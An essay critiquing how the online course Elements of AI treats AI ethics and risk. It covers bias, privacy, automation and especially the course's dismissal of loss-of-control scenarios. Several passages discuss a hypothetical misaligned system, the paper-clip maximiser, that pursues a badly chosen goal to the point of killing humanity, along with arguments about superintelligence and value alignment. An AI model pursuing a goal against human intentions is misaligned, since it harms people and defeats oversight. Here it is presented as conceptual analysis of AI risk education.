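The passage on bias is firm and clear. The course explains that a program for screening job applications learns from past human decisions, including prejudiced ones. Deleting sex and ethnicity from the data may not help, because the program can infer them from names and addresses. The course also uses LinkedIn's search to show how a small bias can grow. Users who searched for an Andrea were asked whether they meant Andrew, and if a few clicked on Andrew out of curiosity, the system would promote him further. The course presents the EU's data protection law as a step towards openness, but asks what would count as an explanation when a neural network has millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine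 its output.

The course's best example on privacy comes from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. Netflix had published film ratings by about 500,000 anonymous users. Many of them had rated the same films on the Internet Movie Database, so the researchers could match the two sets of ratings and link users to their accounts there. As the course's makers point out, a person's taste in films can reveal their politics or sexuality.

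Manipulation comes up mainly as faked video and audio. The chapter does not cover chatbots that persuade people, or social media feeds that keep them scrolling.

The passage on jobs helps learners judge alarming headlines about automation. The makers mock the precision of an Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, because it rested partly on subjective judgments about which tasks a machine could do. They still find the study useful for showing which kinds of job are more exposed. They warn that driving jobs could disappear within a few years and that sudden change could cause mass unemployment, but add that drivers also handle goods and deal with customers, which is harder to automate.

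### "The Terminator isn't coming"

The makers covered loss of control. In 2018 they wrote almost 900 words on superintelligence and robot uprisings, more than on bias or privacy, but used most of them to argue that there was nothing to worry about.

The course describes two disaster scenarios. In the first, taken from the 1984 film *The Terminator*, an AI system becomes conscious and decides that it dislikes humanity. In the second, people tell a highly intelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. It works out that it could make more with the resources human civilisation depends on, and killing everyone would be the simplest way to get them. The second system need not be conscious or dislike humanity for this to happen.

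The makers give two main reasons for calling these scenarios unrealistic. The first is that AI methods are only automated reasoning, built on principles people understand and data people supply. They write that it takes "a (very) lively imagination" to picture linear regression or even a deep neural network becoming conscious and growing into a superintelligence. They accept that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle, but say that superintelligence will not emerge from narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks.

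The second reason concerns the singularity, the idea that an AI system could improve itself ever faster. The makers reply that each improvement would be harder to find than the last. They argue that scientists keep making progress only because whole societies put more and more effort and resources into research, which a machine would not have access to.

They also respond to the paper-clip story. They admit that it is very hard to give a system goals that match human values, which they call the value alignment problem. But they argue that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted the whole planet turned into a paper-clip factory.

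The confident forecast "The Terminator isn't coming" conflicts with the makers' advice, earlier in the same section, to be suspicious of anyone who claims to know the future of AI. Learners who took that advice seriously should have doubted the forecast. The makers also cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that forecasters with many small ideas tend to do better than those with one big one.

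### Why the makers wanted to reassure people

According to its home page, Elements of AI aims to "demystify AI", and its partners wanted people to be "empowered, not threatened". The University of Helsinki's learning objectives from August 2018 include telling realistic AI from science fiction and judging claims about the technology. In *Artificial intelligence needs people*, a University of Helsinki article promoting the course, Roos said that AI would not destroy us but might make us discriminate against each other, and that people had exaggerated the pace of its development.

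These were sensible aims for beginners in 2018, many of whom probably knew AI mainly from films. One exercise asks learners to search for pictures of AI online and consider whether they represent it accurately. The makers also call the Terminator a red herring that distracts people from real threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

But "empowered, not threatened" describes how people should feel, and whether they should feel threatened depends on how large the risks are. Someone who learns about a real danger may reasonably become both more worried and better able to do something about it.

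No critic seems to have published an objection to how the course presents AI risk, but comparing its text with later developments in AI and with Roos's own statements suggests three possible ones.

### Does it underplay loss of control?

The most serious objection is that the course's makers reassured people about losing control of AI with arguments that were already weak in 2018 and are weaker now.

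The course makers' argument about consciousness applies only to the scenario in the film. A system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a badly chosen goal, as their own paper-clip example shows. Understanding the principles behind a neural network doesn't help much either, because people may still not know why a trained network behaves as it does. In their passage on bias, the makers similarly warn that it can be hard to find the part of an algorithm that leads to discrimination.

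The line between narrow and general AI has also blurred. In 2018 it was reasonable to point out that a program for playing Go could do nothing else. Since then, developers have turned language models trained to predict text into systems that write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. That doesn't make them superintelligent, but it shows that training on a narrow task can produce broad abilities.

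The argument about the singularity is better, because discoveries often get harder to make. But the makers assumed that a self-improving system would be cut off from society's resources. AI companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones, and they supply the computers, money and staff. Progress could still slow, but lack of access to resources is no longer a good reason to expect that.

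The makers also claimed that every advance in AI makes people better at controlling its risks. Some advances do, such as tools for detecting fraud. But the claim holds in general only if methods of control improve at least as fast as AI systems, and the makers gave no reason to expect that.

The argument about paper clips is the weakest, because understanding what people want is different from acting on it. A machine could understand that nobody wanted the planet turned into a factory and still build the factory, because its goal is to make paper clips, not to do what people meant.

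The makers' reply works only if the machine already has the goal of doing what people meant. Giving it that goal is the value alignment problem, which they had just described as very hard. Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem and could make a badly chosen goal more dangerous, because a cleverer machine would pursue it more effectively.

The course's makers were writing for beginners at a time when the best-known AI systems played board games or labelled photographs. They also told learners that value alignment is very hard, which many introductions would have left out. These points defend the 2018 course well, but they are a poor reason to teach the same text now that AI systems can do so much more.

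### Could it frighten people needlessly?

The opposite objection is that talking about distant dangers, or even present harms, makes people afraid of a technology that could help them. The makers come close to saying this when they accuse journalists of using the Terminator to attract clicks. The team behind the French course partly inspired by Elements of AI found that fear was its learners' main response to AI. Such fear could put people off using AI or learning about it.

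The chapter is unlikely to have this effect, because the makers usually follow a problem with something people can do about it. After showing how companies can identify anonymous users, they introduce differential privacy, which keeps results too coarse for anyone to work back to one person's data. After the warning about mass unemployment, they recommend a broad education and learning throughout working life. In their summary, they say the future is bright, provided that society considers the consequences of AI and uses it for the common good.

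The course could treat loss of control the same way. A page on it could explain how a system might end up pursuing the wrong goal, how serious that would be, and what researchers are doing to prevent it. This would probably frighten people less than the films they have already seen, and it would give them a better idea of what to worry about. Nobody seems to have measured whether learners finish the course more or less afraid, or tested what they learn.

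### Does it teach people to accept AI?

The third objection is that a course with roots in a national plan for economic competitiveness will teach people to accept AI more than to question it. The home page gives some support for this. In its endorsements, the Finnish politician Elina Valtonen says people must find "diverse ways of utilizing AI", and Risto Siilasmaa of Nokia compares AI's impact to that of electricity. One graduate says the course made her comfortable discussing AI in business and might boost her career.

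The chapter is more critical than its advertising, but it has a similar gap. In the summary, the makers call for less bias, better detection of fakes, stronger privacy rules and a fairer sharing of the benefits. In each case they assume that society will keep using AI and should use it better. They don't discuss uses that people might want to refuse altogether, such as a system that decides who gets a loan.

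In *From AI Literacy to AI Agency*, Roos (2024) made a related criticism of AI literacy courses in general. He said that many concentrate on basic understanding, tools, hands-on activities or gaining a "strategic advantage", and that few actively encourage "critical AI literacy", a phrase he takes from Maha Bali. He did not name Elements of AI, but the course does promise basic understanding.

His slides also contain the best reply to the objection. One shows the ranking "Access < Literacy < Agency", which Roos credits to Matti Tedre, who leads Generation AI, a Finnish research project that also includes Roos. It means that having a technology matters less than understanding it, and understanding it matters less than being able to act on what you know. Roos illustrates the first point with One Laptop per Child, founded in 2005, and quotes a verdict that it was naive to expect a laptop to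 cause revolutionary change.

Another slide has a chart with two scales, one from negative to positive attitudes to AI and the other from passive to active. Roos argues that teachers shouldn't necessarily make people more positive or more negative, but should make them more active. He regards ethical and regulatory decisions as political, and says that educators and researchers cannot make them for other people. Making people more active is a better aim than making them feel "empowered, not threatened", because it leaves them free to conclude that a particular use of AI is a bad idea. However, the slides don't mention loss of control, and the harms they do name, such as misinformation and polarisation, are closer to everyday life.

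In the original chapter, the makers already wrote that the most important decisions about AI are political, that everyone should have an equal say in them, and that learners who see a risk should not wait for someone else to react. But in its three exercises, learners only look at pictures of AI, assess an article and describe how AI might affect their own lives, without doing anything about a system that affects them. The makers explain that people in the EU can ask a company what data it holds about them, so an exercise could have learners send such a request and discuss the reply.
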